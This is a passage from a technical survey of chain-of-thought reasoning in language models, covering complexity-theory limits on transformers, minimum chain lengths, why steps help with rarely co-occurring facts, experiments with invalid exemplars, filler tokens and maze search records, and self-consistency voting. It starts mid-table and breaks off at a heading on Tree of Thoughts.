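| Linear | About 1,000 | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do in one reading, including tracking the five objects |
| Polynomial | For n² steps, 1,000,000 | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time (the class P) |

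For the last two rows, they showed how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine by writing one token for each step of the machine. The tokens record what the machine did, and the transformer looks back through them to find what is on the tape at a given place. They also proved that an ordinary computer can imitate a transformer that writes t steps, in time roughly proportional to t² + n². A chain of polynomial length therefore can't take a transformer beyond P.

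The imitation requires some changes to the standard design. Attention, the part of a layer that collects information from other tokens, has to weight its chosen tokens equally and ignore all others, including the current token. Each layer must also be able to rescale a selected part of its input, whereas a standard transformer rescales all of it. The upper limits in the table hold with or without these changes. Merrill and Sabharwal add that a polynomial number of passes through a large model probably takes too much computation to be practical, so the last row is mainly of theoretical interest.

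They found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help. Li and colleagues explain why so few steps add little. If each token is a 0 or a 1, there are only 1,024 possible chains of 10 tokens. A network could in effect check all of them at once and keep the one in which every token is consistent with those before it, using no more depth than a single pass. For a logarithmic number of steps, the number of possible chains grows only polynomially. But a chain of 1,000 tokens has about 10³⁰¹ possibilities, which is too many to check at once.

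Li and colleagues' main theorem assumes constant precision, meaning that the number of bits doesn't grow. They proved that a transformer with T written steps can compute whatever a circuit with T gates can. Each token in the chain is the output of one gate, and the next pass looks up the two values that the next gate needs. The position encodings, which are the numbers that mark where each token stands in the text, store the circuit's wiring. The proof therefore allows a different transformer for every input length, whereas an actual model has to use the same parameters for short and long inputs.

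### Which assumptions are still unproved?

Feng and colleagues' impossibility results depend on the unproved assumption that TC0 and NC1 are different, and so does the claim that a log-precision transformer can't track five objects directly. If the two classes were the same, a fixed-depth method for swaps would exist and this part of the argument would fail. Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that a logarithmic number of steps isn't enough to determine whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another. This problem is in the class NL, and their conclusion depends on another unproved assumption, that L and NL are different.

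No such assumption is needed to prove that writing steps adds power to transformers with constant precision. Li and colleagues proved that without steps, these transformers can solve only problems in AC0, which is like TC0 but lacks majority gates. Theorists have known since the 1980s that AC0 is smaller than the classes above it.

AI systems settled many old questions in complexity theory in 2026, but apparently not whether TC0 differs from NC1 or L from NL. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow covers OpenAI's October release in *Open No More* (2026), on his blog Computational Complexity. The release included a proof that randomness adds no power to computation with logarithmic memory, which shows that some classes are equal but does not separate L from NL. In November, Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Fortnow writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof provides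 no technique for separating the traditional classes. P versus NP was still open in early December, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), but none of the theorems about chains of thought depends on it.

### How short can a chain be?

Long chains take a lot of computation, so it is useful to know how short they can be. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved minimum lengths for several problems without assuming that any complexity classes differ. They had to simplify attention so that it takes information from only one token at a time, the one with the highest score.

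They found that if a machine with a fixed number of states can solve a problem, a transformer needs either no chain at all or one whose length grows in proportion to the input. Tracking five objects requires a chain that grows. The model might be able to write the row after every second or third swap, but twice as many swaps still require a chain about twice as long.

They also found that computing the median of a list or the middle digit of a product requires a chain that grows at least in proportion to the input. For the whole product of two N-digit binary numbers, they constructed a chain of about N log N steps, much shorter than the roughly N² steps of the method taught in school. Deciding whether one point in a network can be reached from another requires a chain that grows with the number of links times the logarithm of the number of points.

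Their proof is easiest to follow for parity, the question of whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Fixing some of the digits in the right way makes the model's attention depend almost entirely on them. If the chain is short, fixing a few more digits determines every token in the chain and therefore the answer, even though most of the string can still vary. But changing any one of the remaining digits changes the parity, so a short chain can't give the right answer for every string.

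Parity, multiplication and the median are all in TC0, but transformers have trouble learning them without steps. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on parity for strings of up to 500 digits, with a chain that gave the parity of the first digit, the first two digits, and so on. Training still succeeded when they kept only every second or third step, but not when they left out more. With the full N log N chain, small models also learned to multiply binary numbers of up to 16 digits, which they did not learn to do reliably without it.

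These limits apply to the hardest inputs and to one simplified kind of attention. Researchers don't yet know whether ordinary attention allows much shorter chains that a model can learn. When the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini worked on parity and multiplication, the length of their chains grew at least in proportion to the length of the input. This is consistent with the theory but doesn't prove that the ‌chains had to be that long.

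### From possible models to trained ones

These theorems describe what a transformer could compute with the right parameters. They don't show that training finds those parameters, and for parity it often doesn't. To explain this, Amiri and colleagues cite Hahn and Rofin (2024), who found that a transformer can compute a function that depends on every digit only if its parameters are very finely tuned. Small changes to the parameters ruin the result, so training tends to miss such solutions on long inputs. With a chain, each new token depends on only a few earlier ones, and training finds the necessary parameters much more easily.

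The theorems also can't explain why CoT prompting hurt small models. A transformer with five layers can in principle do long arithmetic by writing steps, so those models had enough layers. They must have lacked something else, probably the ability to write correct steps.

The theorems also don't give the length at which a direct answer starts to fail. They show only that for any fixed number of layers, some input is too long. Combining 1,000 swaps takes only 10 rounds, so a model with dozens of layers could in principle handle quite a long list in one pass. Only experiments can show how much of this a trained model manages. Most grade-school word problems need just a few operations, so a strict limit on depth is unlikely to be the whole reason CoT helped PaLM so much on GSM8K. More likely, the model had learned to do each operation separately but had never learned to do several within one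 pass.

Finally, the proofs assume that every written step is correct. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it completes a chain of 100 steps without error only 37% of the time. This may partly explain why the block-stacking results of Stechly and colleagues differ so much from those of Feng and colleagues, whose models did well on longer inputs. Feng and colleagues trained their models on large numbers of correct chains for a single task, while Stechly and colleagues gave general-purpose models a few examples in a prompt.

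### Facts that rarely appear together

The second explanation is about what a model has seen in training. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) uses the example "What is the climate of France's capital?" Wikipedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages are likely to link France directly to the climate of its capital. A model that first writes that the capital is Paris can then use two connections it has seen many times.

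The general version uses conditional probabilities. P(C|A) is the probability of C given A. Suppose that A affects C only through a third thing, B. Then

P(C|A) = Σ_B P(C|B) P(B|A),

where the sum runs over all possible values of B. Say that A is "the town is in the mountains", B is whether it snowed overnight, and C is "the school is closed". Let the probability of snow be 70% in a mountain town, and let schools close on 90% of days after snow and on 10% of other days. The probability that a mountain school is closed is then 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66.

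A model trained on text about mountains and snow, and about snow and schools, but never about mountains and schools, has no direct evidence that mountain schools close 66% of the time. It may instead use the rate at which schools close in general. If it snows on 10% of nights across all towns, that rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, which is far too low for the mountains. If the model first writes down whether it snowed, it can use the two relationships it learned. Each chain contains only one outcome, snow or no snow, so the model has to average over several chains to get close to 66%.

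Prystawski and colleagues proved that steps help in a simple case of this kind. The variables form a line, each depends only on the one before it, and the model sees only neighbouring pairs in training. They assume that training pulls every estimate partway towards treating all values as equally likely. If two variables never appeared together in training, nothing counters this pull, so a direct estimate of one from the other is 50% for a yes-or-no variable. An estimate made through the variables in between is a mixture of the true probability and 50%, so it is always closer to the truth. If the true probability is 90% and has a weight of 0.8 in the mixture, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82.

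They then tested the idea on more complicated networks of 100 yes-or-no variables. For each of ten networks, they trained a small transformer from scratch on a million samples and kept certain pairs of strongly related variables from appearing in the same sample. The transformer then had to estimate one variable of such a pair from the other, either directly or after filling in other variables that it chose itself.

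Steps helped when each sample contained a small group of variables that were close together in the network. They made little difference when each sample contained almost all the variables, or when the groups came from a different network and so contained variables that had little to do with one another. Filling in irrelevant variables did not help either. In every condition where models estimated poorly, their answers were close to the variable's overall frequency, like the 18% in the schools example.

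For strongly related pairs that had appeared together, direct estimates were almost perfect after training on the small groups, so steps could hardly improve them. This may be one reason CoT adds little on many commonsense questions, since related everyday facts usually appear together in text. The theory also predicts gains on questions that combine facts from different sources, but the evidence is mixed. CoT often helped on StrategyQA but hardly at all on HotpotQA. Prystawski and colleagues trained their models only on data about 100 variables, and the models generated chains without examples in the prompt, so the results apply best to zero-shot CoT.

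For prompts with exemplars, Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026) make a related argument in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, that worked steps show the model how to break a problem into smaller tasks it already mastered in training. They object that the explanation based on depth ignores the model's uncertainty about which task the prompt calls for. This is a fair point about general-purpose models, which have to infer the task from a few examples. But such uncertainty can't explain the experiment with five objects, because those transformers had trained on a single task and still failed without a chain.

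### How many examples does a model need?

Reasoning in steps can also reduce how much training a model needs. In experiments by Prystawski and colleagues, a model that trained on small groups of variables and then reasoned in steps made accurate estimates after about 120 million tokens of training. A model that trained on complete samples and answered directly needed more than three times as much training to do equally well, even though it had seen the relevant pairs of variables together.

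The advantage can be far larger when the model has to discover a hidden rule. Amiri and colleagues point to a series of proofs about subset parity, where the task is to say whether a secret selection of the digits contains an odd number of 1s. With 50 digits there are about 10¹⁵ possible selections, and the final answer gives hardly any hint of which one is right until the learner has found the whole selection. If the training examples also show the running result after each selected digit, the learner can start by finding the first two selected digits, for which there are only 1,225 possible pairs, and then find the rest one at a time.

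In *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, Wang, Dong and Lei (2026) ask a similar question about examples in the prompt. They treat reasoning as a Markov chain, a process that moves from one state to the next with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Every example follows the same sequence of T rules. A direct example contains only the first and last states, while an example with steps contains the whole path. Their theory uses a very simple model, which counts how often each state follows another and always predicts the most frequent next state.

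The number of examples a model needs depends mainly on the margin, which is the gap between the probabilities of the most likely state and the runner-up. The number is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the square of the margin. Suppose a process has two states and stays where it is with a probability of 90% at each of five steps. The margin for one step is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. After five steps, the process is in its starting state only 66% of the time, so the margin falls to about 0.33. With this smaller margin, a model that sees only the endpoints needs about six times as many examples. Each example with steps also shows the same rule five times. Together, the larger margin and the repetition reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about 30, leaving aside the constants in the theorem and the time the process takes to visit all its states.

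This advantage is guaranteed only if every step follows the same rule. If the rules differ, the model has to learn each one separately and can't combine observations from different steps. Steps can even make the task harder. In one of Wang and colleagues' two-step examples, the closest decision within a single step is between options with probabilities of 60% and 40%, a margin of 0.2. Over both steps, the closest decision is between 64% and 36%, a margin of 0.28. Because this margin is larger, counting only the endpoints takes fewer examples.

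In Wang and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, steps reduced the number of examples needed more when all the rules were the same, and the relative advantage grew as the steps became noisier. By this account, a task like following a coin through a series of flips should gain more from worked steps than a question that needs a different skill at each step. They tested this explanation only on artificial data and a small task of adding numbers modulo a fixed number, so it is still unclear how much of the difference between real benchmarks it explains.

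## Does the content of the steps matter, or only the extra tokens?

In general-purpose language models, most of the gain from step-by-step reasoning comes from the content of the steps. Extra tokens with no content help only some models, and usually by much less. Two findings seem to contradict this. Examples with wrong reasoning work almost as well as correct ones, and small models trained on irrelevant steps can do better than models trained on correct ones.

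### Equations, dots and late explanations

A chain of thought changes several things at once. It includes the equation to be solved, it puts more tokens before the answer, and it may bring up useful knowledge from training. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes three control experiments that separate these effects. One prompt had exemplars with only an equation before the answer. Another had a row of dots in place of the equation, one dot per character. The last kept the full steps but put them after the answer. The results for LaMDA with 137 billion parameters, in percent:

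| Exemplars | GSM8K | SVAMP | MAWPS | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 29.5 | 43.2 | 49.0 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 35.1 | 50.1 | not tested |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 28.0 | 41.3 | 50.7 |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1 | 30.7 | 43.6 | 50.2 |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3 | 36.7 | 57.9 | 99.6 |

SVAMP is a set of short word problems, and MAWPS combines SingleOp, MultiArith and two similar sets.

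Writing only the equation did not help on GSM8K, because LaMDA often couldn't turn the whole problem into one equation. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in 20 minutes of ping-pong and 25% more in the next 20 minutes. LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6, which takes a quarter of the minutes instead of the points. It also got the arithmetic wrong, since the expression equals 9, which happens to be the right answer. With a chain of thought, it worked out 5 points for the second period and added the first 4 to get 9. On the easier problems in SVAMP and MAWPS, writing only the equation gave a good part of the gain from chain of thought.

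The dots made no difference, so LaMDA did not benefit just from having more tokens before the answer. This was a mild test, though, because the row of dots was only as long as the equation and LaMDA had not been trained to use dots.

Putting the steps after the answer didn't help either. The exemplars still contained the same reasoning, so the gain can't come merely from reminding the model of relevant knowledge; the model has to write its own steps before it answers.

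### Wrong reasoning in the examples

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, gave a version of GPT-3 exemplars whose reasoning made no sense. In one exemplar, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The correct steps are 32 + 42 = 74 and 74 − 35 = 39. The invalid version calculates that the sister has 42 − 32 = 10 more than Leah, adds 10 + 35 = 45, and then subtracts a 6 that comes from nowhere to reach 39. They also tried correct steps in a scrambled order, and steps about something other than the question. The results on 800 GSM8K problems:

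| Exemplars | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4 |
| Correct steps | 48.5 |
| Invalid steps | 39.5 |
| Correct steps, scrambled | 23.1 |
| Steps about something else | 11.0 |

Wang and colleagues stress that exemplars with invalid reasoning kept more than 80% of the accuracy achieved with valid ones. The model scored 15.4% when the exemplars gave only answers, and the invalid reasoning still kept about 73% of the gain over that baseline.

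The model did not copy the bad reasoning. When its final answer was correct, its steps were almost always valid, and its mistakes were of the same types as with correct exemplars. The authors concluded that the model had already learned to solve such problems in training, and that the exemplars mostly showed it what kind of text to write: steps about this question, in a sensible order. This fits the finding by Kojima and colleagues that an instruction alone can elicit steps. When the exemplars' steps had nothing to do with their questions, the model tended to write irrelevant steps too. It did so in 15 of the 20 cases the authors examined, repeatedly writing about cats and dogs or passengers on buses.

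Newer models depended even less on correct exemplars. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) reports that the same invalid exemplars barely changed the accuracy of ChatGPT and GPT-4 on GSM8K.

A wrong step does far more damage when it is in the chain leading to the answer. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) gave models a question and a chain based on the reference solution, cut off before the last calculation. The models then had to complete "The answer is". Replacing one correct step with an incorrect one lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5 to 20 points. On the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA, models given a corrupted chain scored 9 to 34 points lower than when they answered directly, and did no better than chance. So these models used the content of the steps leading to the answer, even though they hardly needed correct reasoning in the examples.

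### Search records from the wrong maze

The strongest evidence that content may not matter comes from models trained on a single task. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 380 million parameters to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. The models started from random parameters, so they had no prior knowledge of language or mazes. All three researchers behind the Blocksworld study also worked on this one.

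The steps came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells it could explore next. For each cell, it adds the distance already travelled from the start to an estimate of the distance left to the goal, then explores the cell with the lowest total. The training text recorded every cell A* added to its list or finished exploring, along with both distances, and then gave the path. Because the rules of A* are exact, a program could check every line a model wrote.

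Some models trained on the correct record for each maze. Others trained on swapped records, each of which came from a different maze with a different start and goal. A baseline trained on paths alone. Each model learned from 500,000 mazes without loops, all made by the same method. The table shows how often the models found a valid path, in percent:

| Training text before the path | Same kind of maze | Kruskal's method | Depth-first method | Caves with loops |
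|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Correct record | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Record of another maze | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 |

Kruskal's method and the depth-first method also produce mazes without loops, but with different patterns of corridors. When Valmeekam and colleagues instead trained models on mazes with randomly placed walls, the models trained on swapped records scored 89.1% on the same kind of maze, compared with 56.2% for those trained on correct records. The models trained on swapped records never wrote a valid record, even when they found the path.

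In a smaller experiment that mixed the two kinds of record, accuracy fell as the share of swapped records rose from zero, then recovered and eventually matched or exceeded the accuracy with only correct records. The paper interprets this to mean that consistency matters more than correctness in the records. A model given a mixture has no way to determine in advance whether a record is worth following.

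The models trained on correct records also sometimes found the right path after an invalid record, and the authors describe the link between valid records and correct paths as loose. On familiar mazes, however, the link was quite close. There, 97.7% of correct paths followed a fully valid record, even though a single error made a record invalid. The link was much weaker on harder mazes. In another experiment, with fewer training examples, the share of correct paths that followed a fully valid record fell from 87.9% on mazes of familiar difficulty to 51.8% on the hardest.

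More training on correct answers could further weaken the link between valid records and correct paths. The group used reinforcement learning that rewarded valid paths and ignored the records. On mazes with randomly placed walls, the accuracy of the model trained on correct records rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths that came after a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

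It is not clear why an irrelevant record helps so much. It gives the network more positions at which to compute before it outputs a path, and the network may also learn general facts about grids from it, such as which cells are neighbours. Comparing these three kinds of training can't distinguish the two explanations. The path is itself a series of moves, so even a model that doesn't use the record can work out each move from the one before, which isn't possible when the answer is a single word.

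### Can dots do the work of steps?

Filler tokens are tokens that carry no information about the problem, such as a row of dots before the answer. In early tests on commercial models, they mostly did not improve performance. According to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024), Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common benchmarks with filler tokens than when they answered directly.

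Pfau and colleagues then showed that a small model can learn to use filler. In their main task, 3SUM, the model gets a list of short strings of digits and must say whether the digits of any three strings add up to a number ending in 0 in every position. For 05, 75, 22 and 13, the answer is yes, because the first digits of 75, 22 and 13 add up to 10, and so do the second digits.

"Let's Think Dot by Dot" trained transformers with four layers and 34 million parameters. With six strings of three digits each, the models learned the task with or without dots. With 12 strings, models that had dots before the answer reached 100% accuracy. Models without dots scored 66%, close to guessing, even after five times as many passes through the training data.

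A network can use the dots to add up pairs of strings, with a different pair at each dot. Twelve strings make 66 pairs. In the next layer, the network checks whether any third string completes each pair, and the final token checks whether there was a match anywhere. To test whether the dots held useful results, the researchers froze all but the last attention layer of a trained model and retrained that layer to answer after fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them.

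The models learned to use the dots from a mix of training examples. Half contained dots, and the other half contained a chain of thought with the pair sums written out in a fixed order. When all the examples contained dots, accuracy on lists of 14 strings stayed at about 71%, the same as without dots. The models also failed to learn in eight of nine runs when the written chains used an earlier result to decide what to calculate next. Such chains are closer to how people solve problems, so ordinary text probably offers little training in using dots.

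### More width, but no more depth

Filler tokens, such as dots, give a transformer more parallel computation but no more serial computation. When the model writes out a reasoning step, it feeds a finished result back into the first layer, and the next pass can build on it. A dot carries no result back because it is the same whatever the network has computed.

The network can still compute something at each dot, and later positions can read the result, but only at a higher layer. Information therefore never moves back down the network, and it goes through the same number of layers whether there are 10 dots or 10,000.

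This is enough for 3SUM, because no pair sum depends on another. It doesn't help with a long list of swaps, because the network has too few layers for all the rounds of combining. A transformer with filler can still solve only problems in TC0, the class used in the theorems about serial depth, as long as the number of filler tokens grows at most polynomially with the input. Pfau and colleagues argue that filler probably lets it solve more of the problems within that class.

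Each filler token gives the model another pass through all its layers. These extra passes add width rather than depth, because a pass over a dot can't start from the finished result of the pass before. Pan and colleagues explain the results differently in their survey, where they write that the extra passes add depth.

### Filler in general-purpose models

By late 2025, some commercial models benefited from filler. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave models 907 mostly easy competition problems and made them answer immediately. Adding a count from 1 to 300 to the prompt, before the answer, raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51%. Repeated dots and 300 words of "lorem ipsum" dummy text worked about as well, so the gain did not depend on counting.

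Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the same problems when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Filler closed about an eighth of the gap between direct answers and full reasoning, but it also used far fewer tokens.

Greenblatt found larger gains on a set of generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations each. In percent, with a count from 1 to 100 as filler, or with the problem given ten times:

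| Model | No filler | Filler | Problem repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.3 | 35.0 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2 | 56.8 | 60.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 31.8 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 17.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro did much worse with filler, and the small changes for GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 could be due to chance. Repeating the problem was generally more reliable than adding filler. That may be because a transformer can use only earlier tokens as context for each token, so it processes the start of the first copy without the rest of the problem but has the whole problem available when it processes the second.

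Greenblatt did not choose problems that are easy to divide into independent parts, and he considers mathematics unusually serial. But parts of a calculation can often be done in parallel, such as two separate brackets in a long expression. The competition problems also involved a lot of arithmetic, and he could not rule out that filler helps only with arithmetic.

Meaningless tokens can raise a model's score even when the model doesn't use them to compute. In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) put long rows of slashes and similar symbols before the question, and the scores of six models rose, mostly by small amounts. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B went from 63.9% to 65.9% and Llama-3.1-8B from 41.8% to 42.1%. A model can't work on a question at positions that come before it, so extra computation doesn't explain these gains.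 Shi and colleagues attribute them to a change in the first layer, where the slashes take up some of the attention and make other internal signals stronger. Greenblatt's filler came after the problem, where the model could use it for computation, but his results don't show how much of the gain came from that.

Models can also learn to use a special "pause" token. Pan and colleagues cite Goyal and colleagues (2024), who found that the tokens improved results on tasks from question answering to mathematics. Wang and Reid point out that those models' initial training had included pause tokens.

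### Short and long versions of the same reasoning

Wang and Reid tried to separate the effect of length from that of content in chains that models write themselves. Comparing short chains with long ones isn't enough, because models tend to write more when a problem is hard or an attempt is going badly. In raw samples from the reasoning model Qwen3-4B, longer chains were associated with lower accuracy.

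They therefore had each of 25 models answer the same questions many times. For each question, they looked for two answers that followed the same plan, one with at least 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. Another language model, which could not see the numbers, judged whether the plans matched, and Claude Opus 4.8 repeated much of the judging as a check.

On MATH-500, longer answers from 13 reasoning models by a range of developers were only 0.5 points less accurate on average. For five models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1, longer answers were 1.9 points more accurate, or 3.2 points using the second judge's matches. Models without such training showed no clear effect on MATH-500, but some were more accurate with longer answers on GSM8K, including Mistral-7B, which gained 7.9 points.

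Wang and Reid then had a language model label what the additional text was doing, without telling it which answers were correct. Restating or elaborating on a step never distinguished the longer answers that did better from those that did worse. Checking, such as putting the result back into the original equation, did distinguish them in the DeepSeek models and some others.

They also tested padding directly, using the chains based on reference solutions, by giving six models about 1,100 GSM8K problems each. A concise chain, averaging 19 words, raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points over direct answers. Padding that chain to about 119 words with fluent but irrelevant text then changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points. A fuller account of the same steps, about 139 words long, beat the padded chain by 2 to 25 points on all six models.

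The paper describes the padded chain as equal in length to the longest version of the steps, but that version had about 285 words, so the 139-word chain is the fairer comparison. Mistral-7B gained a statistically significant 4.9 points from padding, although the paper concludes that filler recovers none of the benefit of a longer explanation. The other five models showed no clear gain, and two did slightly worse.

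This test gave the models good steps to read, so it doesn't measure how well they would have written their own. In another test, the model wrote the chains itself, and cutting them from about 300 words to 27 while keeping the same calculations caused no detectable loss of accuracy in a sample of 300. Apparently, most of the words in a chain can be removed as long as the intermediate results stay.

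### What the network does with its steps

Some researchers have looked for the parts of a network that use the written steps. Pan and colleagues review several of these studies. Much of this work concerns attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention.

Cabannes and colleagues (2024) found what they call iteration heads, which attend to the steps the model has already written and carry the latest result forward. These heads are direct evidence that a network can use its own text as memory. In a counting task, for example, such a head attends to "Step 4" when the model is about to write "Step 5". A model tracking five objects could use the same mechanism to find the latest row before it applies the next swap.

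Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied tasks in which the model must track a changing state. They found neurons in later layers that each corresponded to a particular state, and the active neurons changed as the model wrote each new step. The mechanism still worked when some steps were missing or contained errors. Rai and Yao (2024) found neurons in Llama-2 that hold partial results, such as the digit carried in a sum.

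Llama-2 relied only partly on its written steps when Dutta and colleagues (2024) gave it questions that required several steps through a hierarchy of categories. Some parts of the network followed the written steps while others worked toward an answer directly from the question, and later layers combined the two routes. A model with both routes can sometimes reach the right answer after a wrong step. It can also write correct steps that have little effect on its answer.

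Pan and colleagues warn that findings from toy models and artificial data may not apply to large models trained on ordinary text. This caution applies to the studies by Cabannes and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, which used artificial tasks, and to the maze and 3SUM experiments, whose models were trained only on those tasks. However, Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar results when they gave an existing model, Qwen3-8B, further training on mazes. The results for Llama-2 and for the commercial models Greenblatt tested come from general-purpose systems.

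Differences in training probably explain most of the disagreement between these experiments. A general-purpose model has learned from text in which the steps usually lead to the conclusion, so it relies on the steps before its answer, and a wrong one can mislead it. A maze model trained on swapped records was trained only on records that were useless as guides, so it does best if it ignores their content and uses the space for something else. This even gives it an advantage on unfamiliar mazes, where a model that relies on its record can make a mistake in the record and follow it to a wrong path.

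## What is gained by sampling and comparing many chains?

Running a model several times on the same question and keeping the most common answer usually raises accuracy. In the first experiments, it raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics by up to 18 percentage points. The gain is smaller when the chains make the same mistakes, and voting doesn't help when the model's most likely answer is wrong. Methods that search through partial solutions or have the model judge its own attempts often do no better than a plain vote that uses the same number of tokens.

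### Temperature and voting

Greedy decoding, which Wei and colleagues used, gives the same chain every time. To get different chains, the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, 0.5 makes them 94% and 6%, and 2 makes them 67% and 33%. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

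Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used sampling to replace the single chain with a vote. Their method, self-consistency, samples m chains, discards the reasoning and keeps the most common final answer:

â = argmax_a Σ_{i=1}^{m} 1(a_i = a)

Here a_i is the answer from chain i, and 1(a_i = a) is 1 if that answer equals a and 0 otherwise. The sum counts the votes for a, and argmax picks the answer with the most votes.

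In one problem, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. PaLM's greedy chain subtracted only the 20 and gave the distance between the stops as 40 miles. Two sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25 miles, in different ways. One calculated 60 − 20 − 15, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. The method relies on correct chains agreeing on the answer more often than incorrect ones do.

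These are some of the results with 40 chains, in percent:

| Test | PaLM 540B, one chain | PaLM 540B, vote | UL2 20B, one chain | UL2 20B, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.5 | 74.4 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| SVAMP | 79.0 | 86.6 | 12.6 | 19.4 |
| MultiArith | 94.7 | 99.3 | 10.7 | 15.0 |
| StrategyQA | 75.3 | 81.6 | 53.3 | 54.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 79.0 | 80.7 | 51.4 | 55.7 |

Sampling 40 chains takes about 40 times as much compute as sampling one, but the first five or ten bring most of the gain. The share of chains that agree also helps indicate how likely the answer is to be right. Voting only works directly when a program can match the answers, as with numbers or multiple-choice options, and not on essays or proofs.

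Wang and colleagues also found that voting could help where a single chain of thought lowered accuracy. On e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored 85.8% with direct answers, 81.0% with one chain and 88.4% with a vote. But this compares 40 chains with one direct answer, so it doesn't show that written steps justify the extra computation on this task.

### When does a vote help?

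Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of five independent chains has a 60% chance of being right. The majority vote is right if at least three chains are right. The probability is 0.346 for exactly three (10 × 0.6³ × 0.4²), 0.259 for exactly four (5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4), and 0.078 for all five (0.6⁵), for a total of 68%. If each chain is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 32% of the time. Adding chains raises the first figure and lowers the second, to about 90% and 10% with 41 chains.

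When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win the vote without a majority, as long as it gets more votes than any other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that voting can produce the right answer even when a model is right only 30% of the time, if its wrong answers are scattered. Accuracy levels off as the number of chains grows. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that the limit depends only on how the model distributes its answers. Leaving aside ties, the limit is the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most likely one.

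On hard tests, voting among chains can reduce accuracy on more questions than it improves. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for a Qwen model and 65.7% for a Llama model. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because accuracy improved greatly on some of the other questions.

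### Errors that the chains share

The 68% figure assumes that chains have the same 60% chance of being right on every question. But all the chains come from one model, so they tend to get the same questions wrong. In the extreme case, all chains are right on 60% of the questions and wrong on the rest, and voting doesn't improve accuracy. In a milder case, chains are right 80% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the other half. A single chain still averages 60%, but a vote of five is right on 94% of the first half and 32% of the second, or about 63% overall.

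Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem match. The Qwen3 models allow a clean comparison because their reasoning mode can be turned on or off without changing their parameters. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the match rate was 38% with reasoning off and 51% with it on. The rate was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, which covered five test sets and two model sizes.

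Reasoning thus made the remaining errors harder to correct by voting, but also left fewer of them. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the eight samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning models and others. For the reasoning models, which already scored around 95%, that was a gain of only 1.1 points.

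Giving confident chains a bigger vote doesn't seem to help. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting the votes, using signals such as token probabilities and the length of the chain, with eight models on five test sets. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote.

### Tree of Thoughts

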